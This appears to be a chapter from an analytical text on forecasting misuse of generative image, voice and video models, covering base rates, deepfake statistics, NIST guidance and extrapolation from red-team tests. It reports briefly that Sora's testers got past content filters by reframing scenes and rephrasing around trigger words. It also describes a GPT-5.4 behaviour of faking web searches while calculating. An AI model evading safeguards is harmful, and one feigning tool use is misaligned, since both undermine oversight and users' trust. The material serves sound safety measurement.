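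The 2018 wager shows how hard it is to work out afterwards what probabilities bettors had in mind. If the two drinks were worth about the same, anyone betting "yes" purely to win should have thought the chance was above 50 percent. Since "yes" lost, that person's Brier score would be worse than 0.25, and a doubter's would be better. But people bet cocktails for fun, so the bettors may not have held those probabilities, and a single result is almost no evidence of skill.

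Part of the difficulty is that a forecasting platform needs an official answer to settle each question, and most misuse has no reliable count. Some published series could provide answers. Forecasters could estimate now how likely it is that the AI-linked losses the FBI records for 2026 will exceed the $893 million of 2025, or that the Internet Watch Foundation will record more than 10,000 AI-generated still images for the year. Such questions would test only forecasts of recorded harm, and the records have gaps, but these forecasts would still be easier to check in 2028 than one that called misuse "likely".

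## Forecasting from earlier technologies and from trends

Most outsiders who warned about deepfakes reasoned from what the technology could do. A forecaster can also start from what happened after earlier technologies came out, or extend the trend in past counts. Both methods produce numbers, which most of the warnings lacked, but the results depend heavily on which cases the forecaster chooses and how they were counted.

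### Reference-class forecasting

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who plan a project concentrate on its details and ignore how similar projects turned out. Kahneman later illustrated this with a textbook he helped write for Israeli schools. His team expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After the team made that estimate, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years.

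Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish expert on large construction projects, turned this insight into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose past cases that resemble the new one. There must be enough of them to show a pattern, and they must be similar enough to be relevant.
2. Write down how all of them turned out, including the uneventful ones, to get a distribution of outcomes.
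3. Place the new case in that distribution, normally near the middle.
4. Move it only for stated reasons, preferably ones that made a difference in the earlier cases.

In 2004, Flyvbjerg helped write guidance for British transport planners that used this method. Planners were to add 40 percent to a railway's estimated cost if they could accept an even chance of overspending, and 57 percent if they could accept only a one-in-five chance. These figures came from past overruns, so planners did not have to guess what would go wrong on their own line. But Flyvbjerg could draw on dozens of finished railways, while a forecaster of media misuse has only a handful of new modalities.

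### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release the first model that turns a few photographs of a person into a three-dimensional double that other people can meet and talk to in a headset. A forecaster wants to estimate how likely it is that, within a year, people will use the model to put real people in degrading scenes without their consent.

She chooses four earlier tools that gave the public a new kind of synthetic media: the face-swapping software of late 2017, Stable Diffusion, ElevenLabs' voice cloning and Sora 2. People misused all four in this way within a year. They made pornography with the face-swapping software and Stable Diffusion, hateful clips in cloned celebrity voices with ElevenLabs' tool, and degrading videos of dead public figures with Sora 2.

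A forecaster who simply used the observed rate would say 100 percent, which is too confident after four cases. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a more cautious rule. If something happened in *s* of *n* cases, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For four occurrences in four cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83 percent. The rule starts by treating every underlying rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of four occurrences in a row is *p*⁴. The rule weights each rate by this chance, which favors high rates. The weighted average of *p* is (1/6) ÷ (1/5), or 5/6.

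The 83 percent estimate depends on several debatable choices. The rule starts by assuming that a misuse rate of 1 percent is as plausible as one of 99 percent. Anyone who knows how people behave online might reject that assumption and give a higher estimate. The four cases are also not fully independent, because people on some of the same forums abused more than one of the tools. The forecaster may also have thought of these four because their abuse became famous. If she added two tightly controlled releases and found no such misuse after either, the rule would give (4 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 63 percent.

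Finally, she might lower her estimate from 83 to 75 percent because few people own headsets, and write that reason next to the number. A consent check would be a weaker reason to lower it, since Sora 2 had one and it did not protect people who had died.

The figure, whatever its exact value, is a poor guide to scale, because one nasty clip and a million of them both count as a "yes". Four cases are also too few to give a useful distribution of sizes. If nothing distinguishes the new release from the earlier ones, it has a one-in-five chance of producing the largest episode of the five, and the earlier cases put no limit on how much larger it could be. Before the Grok episode, a forecaster had no comparable case to include in her reference class.

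### Forecasting the mix of harms

Each kind of harm's share of misuse may be easier to forecast than the total, because the shares can stay much the same while the total grows. The best-known base rate comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. In June and July 2019, Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and reported that 96 percent were pornographic.

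Of the 14,678 deepfake videos counted, 13,254 were on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites. Together these made up 95.8 percent of the total, leaving 622 videos of every other kind.

But the search method was more likely to find pornography than other deepfakes. Ajder and colleagues used software to collect every video on the largest specialist sites. On YouTube, a search for "deepfake" mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so they looked instead at channels that mainly published them. They would have missed a political fake posted by an account that rarely published deepfakes, and anything sent privately. They also counted two pornographic sites whose videos may not all have involved AI.

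Even so, the conclusion that most deepfake videos were pornographic is hard to overturn. For pornography to be only half of the total, the survey would have had to miss more than 13,400 non-pornographic videos, about 22 for each one it found. If it missed nine out of ten non-pornographic videos, pornography would still make up 69 percent of the total.

The pornographic share was also stable over the short period for which there are data. Deeptrace counted 7,964 videos in December 2018, and the total grew by 84 percent over the next seven months. The pornographic share stayed at 96 percent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. A United Nations information page, UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence*, now puts it at 98 percent.

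A forecaster can cautiously use this base rate to predict that most of the three-dimensional doubles people post publicly without consent will be sexual and will show women. It doesn't apply to fraud, which happens in private calls. It would also have been a poor guide to voice cloning, and it did not fit the early coverage of Sora 2, which was mostly about copied characters, dead celebrities and false news. The base rate describes how people use tools that allow sexual content. OpenAI blocked such content in its app, whereas the specialist sites of 2019 existed to publish it.

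*Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests why cheaper tools should help some abusers more than others. It treats the decision to use AI as a matter of weighing likely impact against expense and risk. Propagandists need to build a long-term reputation, and those who distribute their work may fear prosecution. Makers of fake nudes often operate where the law is unclear or unenforced, and scammers are already breaking the law, so using AI adds little to their risk. Sexual abuse and fraud should therefore grow faster than political deception as fakes become cheaper. The campaign advertisements of the 2026 midterms complicate this prediction, although scenes that viewers can recognise as invented are less risky for a campaign than a secret forgery.

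The kinds of victims changed more than the kinds of harm. In the pornographic videos that Ajder and colleagues analysed, every subject was a woman and 99 percent worked in entertainment. A forecaster who relied on those figures would have wrongly expected celebrities to remain the main targets. The same survey described DeepNude, a program released on 23 June 2019 that removed the clothes from a photograph of any woman. After a journalist wrote about it four days later, demand overwhelmed its servers. Its creators withdrew it, admitting that they had "greatly underestimated" the number of requests, but copies kept circulating. Ajder and colleagues correctly predicted that the software would keep spreading and changing, as it did in the nudify services of the following years.

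### Which past cases are comparable

The choice of reference class can matter more than the calculation that follows. At least three are plausible for a new kind of generative media:

| Reference class | What to expect from a new modality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Photo editing since the 1840s | Familiar kinds of abuse, with trust recovering as professions adopt rules | Each fake took skill and time |
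| Generative media since 2017 | Abuse within days or months, much of it sexual | Few cases, with overlapping users |
| Consumer technologies open to fraud, such as the telephone and email | Fraud that adapts and never quite goes away | No bearing on sexual or political fakes |

A forecaster can use different reference classes for different questions. Earlier generative media are the closest comparison for predicting how soon abuse will begin. Email is a better guide to how long fraud will last, because criminals still use it to trick firms out of billions of dollars a year. The choice is hardest for public trust, because the history of photography and the recent history of AI support different forecasts.

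### The argument from faked photographs

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023) criticises writers who expected deepfakes to destroy people's ability to learn about the world from recordings. In his view, they assume that watching a video used to be like seeing the event in person. He argues that viewers have always relied on a social practice. People can trust a news photograph because photographers and editors follow rules and face consequences for breaking them. Fakes gradually weaken that practice, he argues, but do not change the nature of the evidence.

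One of his historical examples is the photographer Eugène Appert. After the French army crushed the radical government of the Paris Commune in 1871, Appert sold pictures that showed its supporters committing atrocities. He made them by photographing actors and replacing their heads with those of real communards. His other examples include film-makers who used toy boats to fake naval battles in the Spanish-American War, and newspapers in Europe and the United States, which routinely altered their photographs by hand in the late nineteenth century.

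The alarm about faked images was also old. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold portraits with ghosts in them, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1985 a magazine announced on its cover that digital retouching was the end of photography as evidence.

Habgood-Coote argues from this record that the burden of proof is on the pessimists. If widespread fakery were enough to make recordings worthless, they would have been worthless by 1900. Instead, press photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and made "faker" an insult, and manipulation became less common after the 1930s. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* adds that the collapse that seemed imminent in 2018 has not happened.

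Laplace's rule shows the limits of this argument. If the alarms of 1869, 1985 and 2018 are three cases with no collapse, the chance of a collapse after the next alarm is (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20 percent. Three cases cannot justify much confidence, and Habgood-Coote naturally picked examples that suited his argument. Newspapers had also been faking pictures for decades before the new norms took hold, so even if the same recovery happens again, a generation could live through the bad period.

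### The reply that costs and realism have changed

Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that AI has made fraud, propaganda and defamation cheaper and possible for more people, though none of them is new. Someone can now make thousands of versions of a fake, test which works best and adapt each one to a particular victim. Chatbots can hold the conversations that a swindler once had to conduct in person. Banks, courts and newspapers have often accepted a familiar voice or a plausible document as proof because it was expensive to forge, but forging them is becoming cheaper.

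*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) makes a similar comparison with Photoshop. It argues that generative models take much less skill to use, produce more realistic people and can place a person in almost any setting instead of altering an existing picture.

Part of Habgood-Coote's case is also out of date. He wrote in early 2023 that making a deepfake took many images of the target, considerable computing power and knowledge of the software's quirks, and that the best ones relied on skilled impersonators. In 2019 one commercial service did require 250 photographs and two days of processing. By March 2026, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a single photograph was enough to make a convincing video of a real person. Hwang had also assumed that attackers would continue to need substantial resources, which weakened the forecasts.

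Norms can work even when faking is easy, so this does not refute the historical argument. Photoshop made manipulation easy for amateurs, yet reputable newspapers still do not print doctored photographs. But a newspaper can enforce that norm by dismissing a photographer who fakes a picture, and this penalty does not apply to anonymous accounts. The norms that restored trust in photojournalism depended on a limited number of publishers with reputations to protect.

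The philosopher Don Fallis describes the loss in a way that makes this dispute partly measurable. A video is informative if it is much more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not. Suppose a video of a politician taking a bribe surfaces in 20 percent of cases where the bribe happened and in 0.1 percent of cases where it did not. The video is then 200 times as likely if the story is true. If easily made fakes raise the second figure to 2 percent, it is only ten times as likely, which makes the video much weaker evidence but still worth something. How far trust should fall depends on how often people circulate fakes where the viewer found the video, which will differ between a newspaper's website and a stranger's message.

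The history of photography seems the better guide where a fake has to convince an audience that can check its source. The 2024 elections, in which simple conventional fakes mattered more than AI, fit that view. Photography is a poor guide where the number of fakes matters or where a picture does harm even if nobody believes it. The Grok images humiliated women although everyone could see that a chatbot had made them. Habgood-Coote would probably agree, since he argued that pornographic deepfakes do harm without persuading anyone they are genuine. His base rate applies to the collapse of trust, so it gives forecasters no reason to predict that abuse of individuals will stay limited.

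### What NIST asks developers to estimate

Voluntary guidelines from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommend comparison with earlier models. The guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), are also known as NIST AI 800-1. The second draft came out in January 2025, and NIST invited comments until 15 March (*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2025). *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still described the guidelines as a draft when it was updated in March 2026.

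The guidelines ask a developer to begin before it builds the model. The developer should collect evidence on how often people misuse "proxy models", meaning models already in use with similar capabilities, and how well those models' safeguards work. For each threat, it should then describe who might misuse the new model, which tasks they would have to complete, how the model would help with each task, and what harm would follow. It should also estimate how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

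That estimate should cover the marginal risk and account for the number of potential abusers, their motives and how well society can defend itself. Before release, the developer tests the model and compares the results with what happened to the proxy models in public use.

This is close to reference-class forecasting, although the guidelines do not use the term. They also recommend that developers record how their past risk predictions compare with the actual impact of proxy models, where they can get the information. These records would be especially useful for judging forecasts. If OpenAI had published such a comparison for Sora 2, it would have had to discuss the false news clips that journalists made with Google's Veo 3 four months earlier.

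The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests numerical and verbal risk estimates "if possible", but leaves developers to work out how to turn evidence from several proxy models into a probability. In comments on the first draft, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues had asked for recommendations on how to make risk estimates and for developers to validate them. The second draft partly addresses validation by asking for the record of past predictions. Estimating risk is harder for a new modality because no close proxy exists. The guidelines advise developers to look at less similar models too and to state how much uncertainty this comparison introduces.

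The guidelines are also limited in scope. They name child abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery as current harms, but they cover only general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and Stable Diffusion had about one billion. Schuett and colleagues suggested stating that image-only models are probably outside the definition. That would make sense for biological weapons, their more usual concern, but it would exclude many of the tools with the longest record of abuse.

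### Projecting the number of recorded incidents

A trend forecast extends past counts into the future. In January 2026, a group that had worked on the problem at a forecasting hackathon published a statistical model trained on the AI Incident Database. It projects 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030, with misuse, misinformation and system safety failures growing fastest. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, and 6 to 11 times that would be roughly 1,400 to 2,560.

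The forecasters used Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected incidents) = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × (years after 2021)

The last term is zero until 2021. Because the equation predicts the logarithm, the expected count grows by a constant percentage each year, and *c* allows that percentage to change once, in 2021, when the recorded numbers began to rise faster. A 6-fold to 11-fold rise over five years means growth of 43 to 62 percent a year.

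In a separate calculation, the forecasters divided each year's total among types of risk, giving extra weight to types that had surged recently. They also scaled up the count for the latest, incomplete year using the usual monthly pattern of reports. They then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range that should contain the true figure nine times out of ten, if the future resembles the past.

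They tested the method by withholding the results for 2022 to 2024 and forecasting those years. It did not beat a simple extension of the recent average every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents jumped. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three years are a short test for a five-year forecast and an average of recent years is easy to beat when incidents are rising fast.

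The larger problem is that the model predicts the number of entries in a database, which also rises when people use AI more or report more of the harm. The model cannot separate these effects from an increase in danger per use, and they alone could produce a rise within the projected range.

The forecasters acknowledged this and mentioned that one person had compiled half of the reports. If that person retired, the recorded trend could change suddenly. Volunteers would also have to process many times as many cases by 2030. If they could not keep up, the count might level off, and a forecast of rising harm would then look like a false alarm.

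The projection assumes unlimited growth and does not account for new laws. It also has no breakdown by modality, so it is little help to a company about to release a voice or video model. It is more useful to the people who run the database, who can use it to plan how many editors they will need.

### From 500,000 deepfakes to 8 million

Many articles about synthetic media report that the number of deepfakes online is rising. Fortune (2025), in a piece by a deepfake researcher, cites the security company DeepStrike's estimate that the number grew from roughly 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025.

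Both numbers began as forecasts. In May 2023 DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection, told Reuters that people would share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media that year. A list of statistics from the marketing agency Spiralytics still gives the figure as the number shared in a single year, though it credits another source. In February 2025 the British government called the 8 million a projection for the year ahead, and Ceartas' *Global Deepfake Statistics & Impact* (2025) puts it in a column headed "2025 (Projected)". By the end of the year, the Fortune article presented the 8 million as an estimate of what had already happened. *Deepfakes Year in Review* (Miyachi, 2026), written for another company that sells detection, did the same.

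None of these accounts describes a count, and nobody appears to have published one. The projection looks like a simple extrapolation. Eight million is exactly 16 times 500,000, or four doublings, which is the result a forecaster would get by assuming that deepfakes doubled every six months for two years.

The growth rates that accompany the figures do not fit them:

| Stated annual growth | Multiple per year | Result for 2025, starting from 500,000 |
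|---|---|---|
| 300% (the rate that gives 8 million) | 4 | 8 million |
| 900% (Fortune and Ceartas) | 10 | 50 million |
| 1,500% (Miyachi) | 16 | 128 million |

Miyachi's figure is the growth over the whole two years, mislabelled as annual. The origin of the 900 percent figure is unclear. Ceartas also gives about 4 million for 2024, which would mean an eightfold rise in one year and a doubling in the next.

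Such an extrapolation can be badly wrong, as an older series shows. Going by Deeptrace's two counts, deepfake videos were doubling about every eight months in the first half of 2019. At that rate, there would have been about 970,000 by the middle of 2023. UNRIC cites an estimate that deepfake videos were 550 percent more prevalent in 2023 than in 2019, which would mean about 95,000 if Deeptrace's total is the starting point. The extrapolation would have been about ten times too high, assuming the two estimates counted roughly the same thing.

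The true number for 2025 could also be far above 8 million. The original estimate covered video and voice, but many people would call an altered photograph a deepfake, and Grok alone posted millions of pictures in the days around New Year. Without a definition of a deepfake, nobody can tell whether the projection was too high or too low.

Financial losses are no easier to extrapolate. In January 2026, Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, published *Facebook led in deepfake-related fraud in 2025* (2026), which put losses from deepfake fraud at $360 million in 2024 and $1.1 billion in 2025, a threefold rise. A later Surfshark tally gives $335 million and $2.52 billion for the same years, a rise of 7.5 times. If losses grew by the same factor again, they would reach about $3.4 billion in 2026 by the earlier tally and about $19 billion by the later one.

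Extending a trend is useful only if someone counts the same thing in the same way each year, and even then the forecast can be wrong. The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated still images fell in 2025. Extending that fall would have produced a forecast of about 3,000 for 2026, less than half the number the Foundation's analysts recorded in the first six months of that year.

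## Extrapolating from small tests to public use

A trend forecast needs several years of counts, which a new modality does not have. But its developer can try to extrapolate from its own tests and previews to the whole public. Public use is far larger than these tests. OpenAI's testers looked at thousands of Sora videos before its release, whereas OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) put public use of the image generator at more than 2 million images a day, from over 1.5 million people. By early November the daily figure was above 4 million, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

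### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose that testers make *n* outputs from requests drawn at random from those the public will make, and that none of the outputs shows a particular harm. If the harm's true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about

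3 / *n*

If the rate were any higher, more than 95 percent of such tests would have shown the harm at least once.

Sora's outside red teamers tested about 15,000 generations. If none of them saw a particular harm, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate would be 3/15,000, or 200 cases per million videos. A test of this size would miss a harm that occurs once in 100,000 outputs about 86 percent of the time, since 0.99999<sup>15,000</sup> ≈ 0.86. In public use, that harm would occur about ten times per million outputs.

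Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean outputs. To measure a rate that low to within about 10 percent, testers would have to see roughly 100 cases, which means making about 10 million outputs. DALL·E's users were making that many images every five days in September 2022.

Counting outputs can also exaggerate how much a test covers. About 300 early users sent Sora 500,000 requests, but one person's requests resemble each other, and misuse depends mostly on whether that person wants to hurt somebody. Treating every request as an independent trial would put the upper bound on the misuse rate at about 1 in 167,000 if none were abusive. If none of 300 randomly chosen people abused the model, up to 1 percent of the public might still do so (3/300). One percent of DALL·E's 1.5 million users would be 15,000 people. Sora's early users were artists and not a random sample, so even the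 1 percent bound does not strictly apply to them.

### Why red-team prompts are not random trials

Red teamers choose requests that they expect the system to handle badly, and they learn from each attempt. OpenAI reported that Sora's testers got past the filters for sexual content by setting scenes in hospitals or in science fiction. They worked out which words triggered a refusal and rephrased their requests. They also used the most worrying videos as starting material for worse ones. OpenAI changed the safeguards during testing, so the outputs from September and December came from different systems.

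The failure rate in a small adversarial test will usually overstate how often ordinary requests go wrong. It can also understate the danger from methods nobody tried, because testing a thousand variations of one method provides little evidence about another.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming is often a kind of "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. Automated red teaming has the same limitation. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it shifts the search towards inputs that work, so it no longer measures how likely anyone was to type them.

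A developer could still learn something about how often misuse will occur from how hard testers had to work to produce it. If a tester got a forbidden video on the second try with an everyday phrase, the public will find that phrase too.

### Scaling up the DALL·E 2 preview

People in a preview mostly make what they want, so their behaviour is closer to public use than a red team's. In May 2022, OpenAI reported that it had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the DALL·E 2 images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flagged images as violations, so confirmed violations made up at most about 0.015 percent of the downloaded or shared images, or 15 in 100,000.

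At that rate, 10 million images downloaded or shared by the public would include at most 1,500 confirmed violations. If the public also included 1,000 determined abusers who were absent from the preview and made 100 forbidden images each, they would add 100,000 violations. The total of 101,500 would be almost 68 times the forecast. Even if filters stopped 90 percent of the abusers' images, the total would be 11,500, nearly eight times the forecast.

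Those 1,000 people would be one in 1,500 of DALL·E's users in September 2022. A random group of 400, about the number who had access in the preview's first weeks, would have a 77 percent chance of including none of them. Even a perfect record of how preview users behaved could therefore have led to a useless forecast.

The preview figure has other weaknesses. It counts only violations that OpenAI's system flagged, so the true rate may have been higher than 15 in 100,000. OpenAI had also asked users not to share realistic images with faces, which removed much of the material useful for forecasting impersonation. It also closed the accounts of users whose violations it confirmed. If it closed accounts equally quickly after general release, few abusers would reach 100 images without opening new ones. A forecast for the public has to estimate how well this enforcement will work with thousands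 of times as many users.

### What adversarial test scores measure

For Sora 2, OpenAI ran thousands of prompts from red teaming through a version of the model that does not refuse requests. It graded the resulting videos and checked how many of the unsafe ones its filters would block. The filters caught 98.40 percent of sexual content that used a real person's likeness and 96.04 percent of sexual content that did not. They also wrongly blocked 2.4 percent of the harmless material in the likeness category.

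The 98.40 percent figure is for individual videos, but a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.6 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 55 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.984⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since the filter may block every version of the same idea, or the user may learn how to avoid it.

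Scores can be impossible to compare when methods get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an experiment in which one method of getting a language model to answer harmful requests scored 89 percent and another scored 31 percent. The experimenters had counted the best of 392 responses to each request for the first method, but had collected only one response per request for the second. With 392 tries, a request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once.

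Errors in judging the outputs can also distort a comparison. In an example from the same paper, two systems both fail on half of the prompts, and an automated judge classifies 80 percent of the outputs from each correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 60 and 46 percent.

OpenAI compared ChatGPT Images 2.5 with its predecessor, Images 2.0, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. The main version of the new model showed an unsafe image for 1.09 percent of the prompts, against 1.64 percent for the old one. This reduction of about a third was not statistically significant. OpenAI published only percentages for each category, so the counts below are the smallest whole numbers that fit them.

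| Category | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 | Smallest counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 4 and 1 out of 193 |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 3 and 1 out of 282 |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 1 and 0 out of 39 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 6 and 7 out of 245 |

If these counts are right, the fourfold fall in sexual images amounts to three pictures. OpenAI's statistical test considers only the prompts on which the two models had different outcomes. In the best case for the new model, there were three of these, all in its favour. Two equally safe models would produce such a one-sided result a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all come up the same. The zero for extremism is also weak evidence, because with 39 prompts the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of nearly 8 percent on the true rate.

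The new safeguards may well be better, but the test was too small to show it. OpenAI also warned in the card that its numbers do not represent how often such prompts arise in ordinary traffic. A larger set of the same kind of prompts would therefore give a more precise score, but that score still would not forecast misuse.

### The missing number of attempts

As with the first Sora, forecasting harm from a filter's score also requires the number of attempts. In simplified form:

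harmful outputs = users × share who try to abuse the model × attempts each × share of attempts that succeed

Adversarial tests help estimate only the share of abusive attempts that will succeed, not how many attempts people will make. If a video service has 10 million users, one in 100,000 is an abuser, each abuser makes 20 attempts, and 1.6 percent of attempts succeed, the service will produce 32 forbidden videos. If one user in 1,000 is an abuser, it will produce 3,200. The harm also depends on what people do with the videos, since one sent to a victim's whole school does more damage than one its maker deletes.

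*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a language model's safeguards. It multiplies the share of users who are adversaries by their success rate. With one adversary per 1,000 users and a success rate of 5 to 25 percent, the expected rate is 5 to 25 violations per 100,000 uses. The analyst chooses the share of adversaries, because the available collections of harmful requests are too narrow to represent real users.

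Developers can't infer the number of attempts at abuse from the number of requests they block, because most blocked requests may be harmless. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are abusive and that a filter performs as Sora 2's did on sexual content with a likeness. It would block about 98 abusive requests and some 24,000 harmless ones. The filter would probably wrongly block a smaller share of everyday requests, since test sets tend to contain borderline material. Someone would still have to review a random sample of the blocked requests to estimate how many were attempts at abuse.

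Past requests are the best available substitute for future ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used them to test several versions of GPT-5. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. Software then counted 20 kinds of bad reply, including forbidden sexual content and lying to the user. After release, OpenAI ran the same count on real traffic.

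Most of the forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

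That is good evidence that representative requests make better forecasts than adversarial ones. But the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, and the first model in a new modality has neither previous rates nor past requests to replay. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Voice cloning was such a change, because people had no reason to ask a text chatbot to copy a former partner's voice. The method is better suited to successors of existing models. For example, OpenAI could have replayed requests made to Images 2.0 to forecast misuse of Images 2.5, although the experiments covered only text and excluded conversations with attached files.

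### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test even when its requests are representative. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes an attempt to predict these failures from near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues call a question's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. This can be above zero even if the question never produced that behaviour in the test.

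The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test question.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. Among *n* public questions, the worst should score about as high as the level that one question in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability through *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

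The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows the Gumbel distribution. The share of values above a given level then falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the probability that the most dangerous question elicits a dangerous answer. Suppose *p* is 10⁻⁸ for 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. If the exponent keeps halving, *p* will be 10⁻² for 10,000 questions, and the worst of 100,000 will produce a dangerous answer one time in ten. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers.

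Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and on information about nine biological hazards. A model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 questions about each. The researchers then used a small set of questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

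A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 percent would count as a success if the truth were anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72 percent of the forecasts were within that margin, but the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

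In most of these experiments the "dangerous answer" was one fixed sentence, because a language model can quickly calculate the probability of a given sentence. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and looked for a key word, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst question would produce that word more than half the time.

### When the public asks different questions

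Jones and colleagues assumed that test and public questions come from the same source and that adversaries do not adapt to the model. Suppose instead that one public request in 10,000 uses a new trick. A test of 900 requests has a 91 percent chance of containing no example of the trick, yet 90,000 public requests will contain about nine. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the other requests, however well it fits them.

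In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in an example they chose to show a large error. They reduced the error considerably by retraining the model so that its rare failures followed the line used for forecasting more closely, but this cannot help a developer who has no idea what the public will ask for.

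Repeating a request also raises the chance of getting a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small language models. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when each was made once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when each was made 10,000 times. To avoid taking so many samples, they altered the model to give harmful answers more often, then reduced the weight of each harmful answer in proportion to how much likelier the alteration had made it. An answer that had become 1,000 times as likely counted as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

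Nobody appears to have published a test of Jones and colleagues' method on a model that generates images, speech or video. In May 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum believed they were the first to apply it outside language models, and their example was a simulated agent avoiding traps on a grid. The recent work on rare failures that Eshra and colleagues reviewed in September concerned language models.

A developer could try this extrapolation on an image generator by making 100 pictures from each of 900 prompts and having a classifier look for the forbidden content. The 90,000 pictures would be about as many as DALL·E's users made in half an hour in November 2022. But with only 100 pictures per prompt, the developer could not distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. They would need many more pictures from the riskiest prompts, or a classifier that scores how close each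 picture comes to breaking the rules.

The 900 prompts would still have to resemble the public's requests, which a developer can't know before the first release of a model for a new kind of media. Jones and colleagues suggest also using their method to monitor a model already in use. A developer could fit the line to requests from the first days after release and forecast the worst failures of the following months, provided that abusers had not yet changed their methods.

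## How the choice of testers and their terms bias the forecast

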